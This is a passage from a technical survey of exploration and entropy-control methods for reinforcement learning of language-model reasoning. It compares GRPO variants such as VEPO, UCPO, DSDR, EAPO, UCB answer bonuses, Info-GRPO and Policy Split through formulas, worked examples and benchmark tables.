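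The exact gradient of the objective alone would close the gap once accuracy exceeds $1-\tau$. The implementation loses this property because GRPO also penalises wrong responses, which shifts their probability to the correct responses in proportion to the probability each already has. In Lochab and colleagues' toy experiment with 20 outputs, a higher $\tau$ kept the probabilities of the three correct outputs more even, as this reasoning predicts, and the probability of wrong outputs stayed negligible at every setting.

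Whole responses from a language model can differ in probability by far more than 0.70 and 0.05 do. In the earlier distribution over 150,003 tokens, the log-probability of the sampled token has a variance of about 1.1. For a response of 1,000 independent tokens, the total log-probability therefore has a standard deviation of about 33 nats, which corresponds to a factor of about $10^{14}$ in probability.

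With differences that large, the least likely correct response gets nearly all of the weight that is based on $1/q_i$. For four correct responses at $\tau = 0.5$, the weights become 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.625. The first term in the formula limits this imbalance. With eight correct responses at the default $\tau$, the least likely one gets three times the weight of each of the others, however improbable it is.

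But that response doesn't necessarily contain a rare idea. If a model uses one strategy a quarter as often as another, the log-probability falls by only 1.4 nats, far less than the 33 nats of variation from wording. In this example, 100 extra tokens also lower it by about 39 nats. As written, UCPO therefore gives extra reinforcement to whichever correct response had the most surprising wording, and that will often be a long one.

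### Weights that grow with length

VEPO's weights depend on the logarithm of the probability, so they vary much less. Its gradient adds

$$-\beta\,\big(1+\log\pi(y)\big)$$

to the reinforcement of each correct response and nothing to wrong ones. Fu and colleagues use $\beta = 0.0001$. A 1,000-token response that averages 0.36 nats per token has a log-probability of about −360 and gets an extra 0.036. A response twice as long gets 0.072. For comparison, GRPO's advantage for a correct response is 1.73 when two in eight are correct.

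(GRPO's formula averages over the tokens of a response, while VEPO's sums over them. Taken literally, this would make the bonus about a thousand times stronger than these figures suggest. Fu and colleagues measured the size of its gradient at a median of 0.18 and 0.15 times GRPO's for the two models, so their code presumably treats both terms alike.)

A response that is twice as long gets twice the weight, so the bonus could encourage padding. Fu and colleagues trained a 7B model with each response's contribution to the bonus divided by its length. It reached an average accuracy of 61.2%, compared with 61.1% for the original version and 58.9% for GRPO. The gain evidently doesn't come from favouring long responses.

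They also tried a constant weight for every correct response, which removes any preference for unlikely ones:

| | Distilled 1.5B | Distilled 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4% | 58.9% |
| Constant weight | 49.2% | 59.9% |
| VEPO | 50.6% | 61.1% |

Reinforcing correct responses more strongly gave 0.8 of the 2.2 points on the smaller model and 1.0 of the 2.2 on the larger one. The preference for unlikely responses gave the rest. It is not obvious why that preference should produce new strategies, because a strategy used a quarter as often as another raises the weight by only 0.00014.

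Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, use the same logarithm much more aggressively. Their method changes the advantage to

$$A_i^{\text{DS}} = A_i + \begin{cases} -\gamma_p\log\pi(y_i) & \text{if correct,}\\ +\gamma_n\log\pi(y_i) & \text{if wrong.}\end{cases}$$

For the Qwen2.5-Math models, both coefficients are 0.01. At a log-probability of −100, a correct response's advantage rises from 1.73 to 2.73 and a wrong one's falls from −0.58 to −1.58. At −360, each advantage changes by 3.6, which is more than its original size. If the formula describes the code exactly, response length strongly affects these advantages. Gai and colleagues did not test a version that corrects for length.

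Their theory starts from a KL penalty of weight $\kappa$ and a bonus $-\gamma\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for correct responses only. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\gamma/\kappa}\;e^{1/\kappa} & \text{if correct,}\\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) & \text{if wrong.}\end{cases}$$

An exponent below 1 brings the probabilities of correct solutions closer together, as it does when a plain entropy bonus is added to a KL penalty. But the plain bonus also flattens the distribution over wrong responses, which makes unlikely errors more common, whereas here the wrong responses keep their old proportions. Unlike the even spread, an exponent above zero also preserves some of the reference model's preference for sensible text.

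Little of that protection remains in their experiments. The trainer uses the current policy's log-probability instead of the reference model's, which changes the exponent to $\kappa/(\kappa+\gamma_p)$. For the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, with $\kappa = 0.001$ and $\gamma_p = 0.02$, the exponent is about 0.05. For the Qwen models used in mathematics, $\kappa$ is zero, so the target is again uniform over all accepted texts.

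Gai and colleagues also prove that their approach is at least as good as a bonus on all responses when both policies stay equally close to the reference model. The printed theorem reverses the inequality for diversity, by the paper's own definition, but this doesn't affect the result because both policies in the proof divide probability among correct responses in the same way. They are therefore equally diverse, and the advantage is in accuracy.

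### Rewarding responses that differ from the rest

A more direct approach is to compare the responses in a group with each other. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DSDR*, give each response a distinctiveness score between 0 and 1. Half of it is the average distance to the other responses according to a text-embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that similar texts lie close together. The other half is the share of the response's formulas that appear in no other response. A correct response then earns

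$$\tilde r_i = 1 + \lambda_d\,\bar d_i,$$

where $\bar d_i$ is the score with a cap and $\lambda_d$ is 0.001. Wrong responses still earn zero.

A bonus of at most 0.001 has a negligible effect in a group with both right and wrong responses. When all eight responses are correct, however, their rewards differ only through the bonus, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If one response scores 0.4 and the other seven score 0.2, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, the same as if the seven had been wrong. The small constant that prevents division by zero may reduce these advantages. DSDR thus gets a learning signal from problems on which GRPO has none, but it also makes ordinary correct solutions less likely.

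DSDR's second part raises token entropy along correct responses, most of all for the distinctive ones. It divides a fixed total weight among the $n$ correct responses in proportion to $e^{\tau\bar d_i}$, where $\bar d_i$ is a response's distinctiveness score. With $\tau = 5$, a response with a score of 0.4 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a score of 0.2. Because the score can't exceed 1, the weights differ by at most a factor of $e^\tau$. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of response length.

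Restricting the entropy term to correct responses gives less protection than it seems to, because raising entropy at a position makes other tokens more likely there, and nobody has checked the responses those tokens would lead to. The term is still an ordinary entropy bonus, applied only to selected responses. Training became unstable when Wan and colleagues raised the term's coefficient above 0.01, and entropy rose excessively when they removed the distinctiveness reward.

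### Problems without a correct response

Bonuses on correct responses cannot help when a group contains no correct response. Fu and colleagues found that 7.1% of groups for the 1.5B model and 1.3% for the 7B model were entirely wrong in the first third of training, falling to 0.9% and 0.1% in the last third. The limitation was therefore minor on their training problems, but it would be serious on problems that the model almost never solves, which offer the most room for exploration.

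Wrong responses may still contain useful beginnings. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, tested this by restarting responses partway through. For each of two models, they chose 20 moderately difficult mathematics problems, with two correct and two wrong responses to each. In every response, they picked one 32-token stretch with high entropy and one with low entropy, and wrote 64 new continuations from just before each. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer:

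| Original response | Model | Restart at low entropy | Restart at high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Qwen3-4B-Base | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Correct | Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Wrong | Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Wrong | Qwen3-8B-Base | 3.2% | 15.9% |

Correct responses that passed through an uncertain stretch were harder to repeat. When a response was wrong, a second attempt was more likely to succeed if it started from an uncertain stretch than from a confident one. Yeo and colleagues matched the positions of the two stretches within the response, so the amount of text left to write doesn't fully explain the difference. However, the sample is small, and second attempts are most likely to succeed on problems of moderate difficulty.

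Their method, EAPO, treats successes and failures differently for this reason. It rescales token entropy to a value $h_t$ between 0 and 1 and gives each token the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\kappa\,\mathrm{sign}(A)\,h_t}}{\text{average of this over the response}},$$

where $\kappa$ now sets how unequal the weights are. In a correct response, uncertain tokens get more of the reinforcement. In a wrong one, confident tokens get more of the penalty. If $\kappa = 1$ and a response has as many tokens with $h_t = 0$ as with $h_t = 1$, the weights are 1.46 and 0.54:

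| | Original advantage | Confident token | Uncertain token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | +1.73 | +0.93 | +2.53 |
| Wrong response | −0.58 | −0.85 | −0.31 |

Like the method of Cheng and colleagues, EAPO does not reward the model for being uncertain. It also has no effect on a group in which every answer is wrong, since every advantage there is zero.

The weaker penalty on uncertain tokens probably matters more than the stronger one on confident tokens. Tokens with a probability near 1 have tiny gradients, so penalizing them more has almost no direct effect. Penalizing uncertain tokens less keeps their alternatives available the next time the model reaches that point.

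Gai and colleagues handle failures in almost the opposite way. Their formula penalizes a wrong response more heavily the less likely it was, which concentrates the remaining errors on the most common ones. They report that this improved results more than the bonus for correct responses did alone. Both methods could be right, since one works on whole responses and the other on single tokens. But nobody has compared them in the same set-up, and their explanations of what to do with an unusual failure are hard to reconcile.

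### Gains and costs

These are average scores for GRPO and for each method. The EAPO averages weight its six benchmarks equally.

| Method and model | Benchmarks | One sample (%), GRPO → method | Several samples (%), GRPO → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCPO, distilled 1.5B | 5 | 41.75 → 39.71 | Pass@64: 74.81 → 78.27 |
| UCPO, distilled 7B | 5 | 47.38 → 47.62 | Pass@64: 79.69 → 83.30 |
| UCPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 34.05 → 33.94 | Pass@64: 68.37 → 73.19 |
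| VEPO, distilled 1.5B | 6 | 48.4 → 50.6 | Pass@32: 70.1 → 71.6 |
| VEPO, distilled 7B | 6 | 58.9 → 61.1 | Pass@32: 77.2 → 78.5 |
| DSDR, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5 | 24.0 → 25.6 | – |
| DSDR, Qwen3-1.7B | 5 | 29.7 → 36.8 | – |
| DSDR, Qwen3-4B | 5 | 39.6 → 46.8 | – |
| EAPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 6 | 24.5 → 31.0 | Pass@32: 50.4 → 61.3 |
| EAPO, Qwen3-8B-Base | 6 | 26.8 → 34.0 | Pass@32: 52.2 → 65.6 |
| EAPO, Qwen3-4B | 6 | 70.4 → 72.4 | Pass@32: 86.6 → 88.9 |
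| EAPO, Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO | 6 | 73.3 → 74.3 | Pass@32: 88.8 → 91.4 |

VEPO's gain of about two points is the best established. Fu and colleagues trained VEPO and GRPO from the same three random seeds at each of two model sizes. In all six comparisons, VEPO had higher single-sample accuracy, by 1.9 to 2.4 points, and higher Pass@32, by 1.2 to 1.6 points. VEPO made each training step about 10% slower, but it reached GRPO's final accuracy in 80% of the time on the smaller model and 86% on the larger one. The plain bonus gained only 0.3 points in the same set-up.

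On the smallest model, UCPO increased coverage but lowered single-sample accuracy. Average Pass@1 fell by 2.0 points, and accuracy on MATH500 fell by 3.6 points. The drop doesn't look like chance, because Pass@1 was also at least 1.3 points below GRPO's at four of the five values of $\tau$ that Lochab and colleagues tried. On the two larger models, Pass@1 hardly changed.

Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points, but nearly three quarters of the combined gain across the three models comes from UCPO solving only 13 more AIME problems than GRPO in total. Lochab and colleagues also chose $\tau = 0.2$ because it gave the highest Pass@64 on the test benchmarks. At 0.5, the value in the worked example, Pass@64 on four benchmarks was 80.9%, below GRPO's 81.9%.

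Other methods came close to UCPO on Pass@64 but lost more on Pass@1. Training the 1.5B model directly on a Pass@k reward gave a Pass@64 of 77.9%, 0.4 points behind UCPO, but a Pass@1 of only 35.1%. UCPO adds almost no computing time because it only changes the weights of responses that GRPO has already sampled.

DSDR and EAPO show the largest gains in the table, but these are harder to interpret because neither paper includes the plain bonus as a baseline. The DSDR comparison is also inconsistent. For the Qwen3-4B version without the link between DSDR's two parts, Wan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 32.0% from one response per problem and 41.2% from 16. Both figures estimate the same quantity, and the gap appears even on benchmarks with hundreds of problems, so the two evaluations probably differed in more than the number of responses.

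EAPO's gains were 6.5 and 7.2 points on base models but only 2.0 and 1.0 on models already trained in reasoning. Yeo and colleagues also tested the method of Cheng and colleagues, which reinforces uncertain tokens more after correct answers and penalizes them less after wrong ones. It beat GRPO on three of the four models, by up to 1.0 point, though it had lost all six earlier comparisons. EAPO works similarly but also divides a fixed total among the tokens, which may be why it did better.

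Gai and colleagues report that Differential Smoothing raised Pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and Pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points across three models and five mathematics benchmarks. On Countdown, it raised Pass@k by about four points at every $k$ they tested. It also beat both a plain entropy bonus and an entropy penalty on Countdown and MATH500.

### Does the model know more ways to solve a problem?

Pass@k rises when a model finds more strategies, but also when it becomes more accurate with the strategies it already has. Counting distinct correct solutions is a better test of whether the model has found more strategies.

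Lochab and colleagues measured the share of formulas that appear in only one correct response. This share averaged 0.215 for UCPO and 0.182 for GRPO. On AIME, it was 0.218 for UCPO and 0.150 for GRPO. But the share depends on the number of correct responses. If each correct response has a 10% chance of containing a certain formula, then a formula found in one response is absent from all the others 73% of the time in a set of four, but only 4% of the time in a set of 32. A less accurate model can therefore look more diverse without using more strategies.

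Fu and colleagues removed this bias by comparing equal numbers of correct responses. They drew 32 responses per problem on MATH500 from the 7B models trained with GRPO and VEPO, and kept the 441 problems on which each model had at least eight correct. They then took eight correct responses from each model, removed the final answers and used a text-embedding model to group responses with similar reasoning. They averaged the results over 10,000 random draws:

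| | GRPO | VEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct strategies per problem | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| Effective number of equally common strategies | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Share of responses using the commonest strategy | 68% | 61% |

The increase of 0.37 strategies has a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.50. The increase was 0.31 with a different embedding model and 0.34 when the compared responses had similar lengths, so neither the embedding model nor response length explains it.

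Different wording could still explain part of it. Two annotators judged whether pairs of responses used the same strategy, ignoring wording and notation, and Fu and colleagues used such judgments to set the threshold for grouping. On separate test pairs, the grouping had a precision of 88% and a recall of 84%. If a positive pair is one that shares a strategy, the grouping wrongly separates about one such pair in six. VEPO rewards unlikely wording, so this may happen more often to its responses. An analysis of the grouping errors for each method would show whether it does.

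The test also covers only problems that both models solve fairly often. It shows that VEPO preserves more ways of solving these problems, but they are the ones where a second strategy is least needed. Fu and colleagues did not run the test on the plain bonus or the constant-weight version, so it is unclear how much of the extra variety comes from VEPO's preference for unlikely responses.

Wan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the diversity of 32 responses to each problem on a scale of 1 to 10. DSDR scored higher than DAPO on all four benchmarks. The ratings apparently cover both correct and incorrect responses, so more varied wrong answers could also have raised them.

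For hard problems, the most informative comparison is with the base model at very large $k$. Gai and colleagues measured how far Pass@k was above or below the base model's:

| $k$ | GRPO | Differential Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 4,096 | −2.6 | +1.9 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

As the number of samples grew, GRPO eventually fell behind the base model, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues, while Differential Smoothing stayed ahead of it. Differential Smoothing beat GRPO at the low and high ends of the sample range, but was up to half a point worse between 16 and 128 samples.

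More variety is worth most when a problem has many solutions. Gai and colleagues had GPT-5 estimate the number of different solution approaches for 200 problems from each of four tasks, and compared this with the effect of a plain entropy bonus on Pass@8:

| Task | Approaches per problem | Change in Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0 points |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0 points |
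| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0 point |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4 points |

The order fits the idea that a bonus on all responses helps only where there are many correct solutions. But there are only four tasks, and they also differ in model, response length and training set-up. The bonus coefficient was 0.05, five times the value that ruined accuracy on Countdown in Huang and colleagues' experiments with a smaller model. The number of correct solutions may affect whether a bonus is useful, but it can't be the only factor.

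## Can exploration be measured on answers or ideas instead of words?

Exploration can be measured on either answers or ideas. Final answers are the easiest to measure, because a program can compare them and most problems produce only a few different ones. In one set of experiments, a bonus for rare answers raised single-sample accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points over GRPO. Ideas are harder to measure, and methods that try to measure them rely on indirect signs.

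Two responses can share an idea even if almost every word differs. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, one response might pair 1 with 100 and 2 with 99, while another matches each small number with a large one so that every pair adds up to 101. A third might multiply the average, 50.5, by 100. All three are worded differently and reach the same answer, but the first two use the same idea. A bonus can reward variety in wording, ideas or answers.

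Suppose a model writes eight differently worded responses to a problem, of which six give the answer 12 and two give 15:

| What counts as different | Distinct items | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 8 | 2.08 nats | 8 |
| Final answer | 2 | 0.56 nats | 1.75 |

The other 1.52 nats come from different ways of writing the same answer. Rewording a response leaves the answer entropy at 0.56, but if two of the six responses that answer 12 switched to a third answer, it would rise to 1.04. In real responses, wording accounts for an even larger share of the entropy. A 1,000-token response with 0.36 nats per token has 360 nats of sequence entropy, whereas fifty equally common answers have only 3.9 nats of answer entropy.

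Measuring entropy on answers also greatly reduces the conflict between entropy and accuracy. If a problem has 50 possible answers and one is correct, the policy that maximizes reward plus $\beta$ times answer entropy is wrong 0.2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. It is wrong more than half the time only when $\beta$ is above 0.26, however long the responses are. In the earlier 1,000-token example, which measured entropy on whole texts, that threshold was about 0.0001.

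Most mathematics problems have one correct answer, so a model that always finds it has no answer entropy left. A bonus for varied answers can help the model search for the solution, but it can't preserve several correct ways of reaching it. Bonuses for diversity among verified solutions are meant to preserve them.

### Bonuses for rare answers

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) counted the different answers that models gave during training. Even with many samples, the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. GRPO solved training questions faster than the base model at first, but eventually it had solved fewer with the same number of samples. It also tried fewer different answers on questions it had never solved, although those questions gave it no reward signal. Training on solved questions evidently narrows the model's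 behaviour on unsolved ones too.

Their remedy adapts the upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard exploration method that favours options the learner has rarely tried. It adds $c$ times the following bonus to a response's advantage:

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\},$$

where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$. The trainer does not apply this update to the answer itself, only to the reasoning before it. Otherwise the model could collect the bonus by writing a new number at the end of an old argument.

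Song and colleagues tested three versions of this historical bonus and a batch version, which ignores history and penalises answers that recur within the current group. In the example, suppose both answers are wrong, and that in earlier batches 12 came up 100 times and 15 once. GRPO gives all eight responses an advantage of zero. With $c = 0.2$, the bonuses change this to:

| Version | How it works | Answer 12 | Answer 15 |
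|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | the formula above | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| UCB-Mean | subtracts the other responses' average bonus | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| UCB-Con | subtracts a constant, here 0.5 | −0.08 | +0.10 |
| Batch | penalises repeats within the group | −0.125 | −0.025 |

All four versions therefore provide a signal on questions where every response is wrong. Plain UCB also reinforces the answer 12, which the verifier has already rejected 100 times. Song and colleagues suspect that plain UCB solved more training questions but didn't consistently improve test scores because it kept returning to wrong answers like this one.

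They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of problems, with three random seeds each. These are the averages over four mathematics benchmarks at the end of training, as Pass@1 / Pass@32:

| Model and training set | GRPO | UCB | UCB-Con | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 21.5 / 39.5 | 23.3 / 42.5 | 22.8 / 41.7 | 23.8 / 42.6 |
| Llama, DAPO | 19.6 / 36.2 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 22.7 / 41.0 |
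| Qwen, MATH | 38.1 / 59.3 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 38.2 / 61.0 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 39.9 / 58.0 | 39.2 / 58.0 | 41.9 / 58.9 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

UCB-Con had the best single-sample accuracy (Pass@1) in three of the four settings. Batch had the best Pass@32 in three. In the fourth, Qwen trained on DAPO, UCB-Mean (not shown in the table) led with 60.3%. But much of the advantage over GRPO comes from avoiding a decline late in training. At each method's best checkpoint, UCB-Con still gains 1.0 to 2.5 points of Pass@1 over GRPO, while Batch's Pass@32 is within half a point of GRPO's in every setting.

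The two kinds of bonus can fail in different ways. A historical bonus is highest when all eight responses give the same new answer, which doesn't increase variety at test time. The batch penalty is lowest when all eight answers differ, even if the model gives the same eight wrong answers every time. Batch increased the number of different answers per group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions and left it at 2.3 on solved ones.

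At these settings, the bonus doesn't change the accuracy optimum. In a group of eight with both right and wrong responses, every advantage is at least 0.38 in size, while the bonus is at most 0.2, so it can't make a wrong response look better than a correct one. UCB-Mean and UCB-Con also switch the bonus off when the whole group is correct. The extra computation is negligible, since the trainer only compares and counts answers. The method needs short answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most proofs.

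Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to count answers. If there are $K$ possible lines of reasoning but only $m$ answers, the learner's total loss over $T$ attempts can grow with $\sqrt{mT\log T}$, regardless of $K$. This requires the learner to recognise every line of reasoning that leads to an answer after seeing just one. They prove that without any such generalisation, the worst case still depends on $K$. Real models generalise to some extent, so they fall between these two cases.

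They did not compare their bonuses with a plain entropy bonus. They also trained on 996 problems that Llama had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Exploration solved more of these than GRPO did, but no method meaningfully improved test scores.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings rather than texts. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) treats two responses as having the same meaning if they give the same final answer, so in the eight-response example the semantic entropy would be 0.56 nats. The paper's method, SENT, uses semantic entropy to order the training problems, not as a reward. Before training, the model answers each problem eight times, and the trainer sorts the problems from low to high semantic entropy, on the theory that varied answers indicate a hard problem.

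Sorting the problems by semantic entropy leaves the accuracy optimum unchanged, because it affects only the order of training. It requires about as much sampling as one pass through the training set with eight responses per problem. But if a model gives the same wrong answer all eight times, the semantic entropy is zero and the problem wrongly counts as easy.

The formula also weights each answer by the probabilities of the responses that gave it, instead of counting responses. Taken literally, it has the same problem as UCPO's weights, because differences in wording would often give one response nearly all the weight. Semantic entropy would then be close to zero even when the answers disagree.

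On a distilled 1.5B model, SENT reached an average accuracy of 44.0%, compared with 34.9% for GRPO and 40.8% for a plain entropy bonus. The GRPO baseline was weak, since it scored below the 37.8% the model had reached before training. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages over six benchmarks were 42.2% for SENT, 38.7% for GRPO and 39.6% for the entropy bonus. These gains are hard to attribute to semantic entropy, because SENT also applies a KL penalty to low-entropy tokens, most strongly to those with high covariance. Unlike the sorting, this penalty can move the optimum.

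### Tying solutions to a random number

Hu and colleagues try to create variety between whole solutions while keeping each one confident. Their method, Info-GRPO, samples 16 responses per problem. Eight come from the ordinary prompt, and eight from a prompt with an added line that names a random seed between 1 and 10. The trainer adds

$$\lambda\,\big(\alpha H_{\text{plain}} - H_{\text{seeded}}\big)$$

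to the objective, with $\lambda = 0.005$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. This rewards uncertainty when there is no seed and certainty when there is one.

The idea comes from mutual information, which measures how much knowing the seed reveals about the response. It equals the entropy of responses across all seeds minus their average entropy for a given seed. For a problem with ten equally good solutions, each counted as one response, the bracket in the formula compares with true mutual information as follows:

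| Without a seed | With a seed | Mutual information | Bracket at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one solution | The same solution | 0 | 0 |
| Random solution | Random solution | 0 | −1.15 |
| Random solution | A different one for each seed | 2.30 | +1.15 |
| Random solution | The same one for every seed | 0 | +1.15 |

The last two rows get the same score because Info-GRPO measures $H_{\text{plain}}$ on prompts without a seed instead of across seeds, so its objective doesn't require different seeds to produce different solutions. If the model ignores the seed, the two entropies are equal and the added term becomes a penalty on entropy.

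The seeds did affect the model's responses, however. Hu and colleagues used a text-embedding model to compare responses and found that they varied more between seeds than within a seed. They did not run a version with a fixed seed, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from varying the seed and how much from rewarding certainty. Entropy fell faster than under GRPO, which would fit either explanation.

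Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 4.0 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 3.5 on a distilled Qwen 7B model and 2.9 on a distilled Llama 8B model, but only 0.2 on Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, more than half of the gain came from AMC, where two other methods also reached about 80% and GRPO reached only 67%. Each result comes from a single training run, so an unlucky GRPO run may explain part of the difference.

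Adding seeds without the entropy terms lowered the average score on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 45.0% to 42.2%. Setting $\alpha$ to 1, which brings the formula closest to true mutual information, made training unstable and reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 to 52.5%, below GRPO's 57.9%. On Qwen2.5-7B, Info-GRPO produced the most varied responses to AIME 2025 of the six methods compared but solved fewer problems than GRPO. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the base model, which they say produces valid reasoning too rarely for Info-GRPO to diversify it.

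Info-GRPO needs no extra responses and stops using the seeds after training. But it does not fully preserve the accuracy optimum, because it still applies a half-strength entropy bonus on the ordinary prompt, which the model uses in tests.

### A separate mode for exploration

*Policy Split* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives one model two modes. In the high-entropy mode, the model gets a system prompt calling for unusual lines of thought, which it doesn't get in the normal mode. Each mode generates half of the responses. The normal mode learns from correctness alone, while the high-entropy mode also gets a small advantage for tokens that are unlikely in either mode.

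The trainer limits this addition so that it can't turn a penalty into a reward. The addition changes an advantage by at most 1.5% under the published formula and settings. Both modes then learn from all the responses, so a correct solution that only the high-entropy mode found also trains the normal mode.

These are average accuracies on mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Plain bonus | Method of Cheng and colleagues | Policy Split, normal | Policy Split, high-entropy |
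|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.94% | 56.56% | 56.71% | 56.78% | 53.18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.00% | 70.58% | 71.02% | 71.75% | 70.47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.27% | 74.34% | 74.50% | 75.15% | 71.49% |

The normal mode beat GRPO by 0.8 to 1.8 points, and the plain bonus beat it by 0.1 to 0.6. Cheng and colleagues' method also beat GRPO on all three models. These models already had extensive reasoning training, and one more pass over 20,000 problems with GRPO changed their accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

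The high-entropy mode was less accurate per response than the normal mode, but the share of problems with at least one correct response out of eight was 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points higher. This supports the claim that the high-entropy mode finds solutions the normal mode misses.

The separation between the modes is incomplete because they share all their parameters. On the 1.7B model, entropy in the normal mode was twice as high as under GRPO, even though that mode's advantage included no entropy bonus. Entropy in the high-entropy mode was only slightly higher than in the normal mode. Raising the bonus coefficient from 0.03 to 0.1 cut the normal mode's accuracy to 49.2%.

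In principle, Policy Split preserves the accuracy optimum in both modes. When every response is correct, all advantages are zero, and the limit forces the entropy term to zero too. The limit also prevents the entropy term from helping when every response is wrong. Training takes about 1.4 times as long as with GRPO because the model processes each response under both prompts.

### Comparing and correcting gradients

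Another way to compare ideas is by each response's gradient, which is how training on that response would change the model. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) gives more weight to correct responses whose gradients point in a new direction. It reports higher Pass@1, Maj@16 and Pass@k on two sizes of Qwen3 base model, and five times as many pairs of responses with unrelated gradients. That last increase is weak evidence of new ideas, because the method directly rewards it.

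Gradients can also show when an entropy bonus conflicts with accuracy. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a general technique for training on several goals at once, which removes the part of one goal's gradient that opposes another's. If $g_R$ is the reward gradient and $g_H$ the entropy gradient, and their dot product is negative, the corrected entropy gradient would be

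$$g_H' = g_H - \frac{g_H\cdot g_R}{\|g_R\|^2}\,g_R.$$

With $g_R = (3, 1)$ and $g_H = (-2, 1)$, the dot product is −5 and $\|g_R\|^2$ is 10, so $g_H' = (-2,1) + 0.5\,(3,1) = (-0.5, 1.5)$. For a small step, the rates of change are:

| Update | Direction | Reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | (3, 1) | +10 | −5 |
| Reward plus ordinary bonus | (1, 2) | +5 | 0 |
| Reward plus corrected bonus | (2.5, 2.5) | +10 | −2.5 |

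The corrected bonus halves the loss of entropy without slowing the gain in reward. With exact gradients and small steps, it would therefore preserve the accuracy optimum. In the earlier example with one correct and one wrong response, the correction would keep the bonus while the correct response is less likely than the wrong one and remove it afterwards. Reaching 99% accuracy would take about 750 steps, compared with 810 with the ordinary bonus and 1,120 with no bonus.

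No published work appears to apply this projection to the entropy gradient of a reasoning model. The closest is *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), which uses the dot product of the two gradients to decide where to adjust clipping. Projection would require a separate gradient for each goal, which roughly doubles the gradient computation, according to *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025). The projection's guarantee would also weaken, because a reward gradient from a few sampled responses is noisy. If every response in a batch is wrong, that gradient is zero and the projection leaves the entropy bonus unchanged.

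## Can entropy be held at a chosen level?

Yes, several methods can keep a model's average token entropy close to a target throughout training. Their effect on accuracy varies widely between experiments, and the best target differs between studies.

There are two explanations for the plain bonus's poor record. One is that the bonus is sound, but any fixed coefficient is too weak or too strong for much of training. The other is that the bonus is the wrong tool, because reinforcement itself raises and lowers entropy and researchers can adjust those updates directly. On either view, a method can use a fixed setting or respond to the entropy it measures:

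| What the method changes | Fixed setting | Responds to measured entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Plain bonus | Adaptive coefficient, AER |
| Limits on each update | DAPO's higher upper limit | ADAPO |
| Weight of tokens or responses | Clip-Cov, KL-Cov | Positive-advantage reweighting, REPO |
| Sampling temperature | – | SCOPE-RL |

### Adjusting the bonus during training

The useful range for a fixed coefficient can be very narrow. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.001, the bonus slowed the collapse of entropy, but at 0.002, entropy kept rising late in training. Xu and colleagues used 0.01 on the same model and saw entropy and response length surge after about 400 steps. A coefficient that works early in training may therefore stop working later.

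An adaptive coefficient works like a thermostat. Jin and colleagues tested a version from the 2025 technical report on Skywork Open Reasoner 1. At each step $k$, the trainer compares the entropy $H_k$ with a target $\delta$ and changes the coefficient by a fixed amount $\beta$:

$$c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \beta & \text{if } H_k < \delta,\\ c_k - \beta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The bonus applies only while entropy is below the target. If $\beta$ were 0.0001 and the coefficient started at zero, it would need 30 steps to reach 0.003, and entropy can fall a long way in 30 steps. In Jin and colleagues' run, entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. (AEnt's coefficient responds to the size of the shortfall, not just its direction.)

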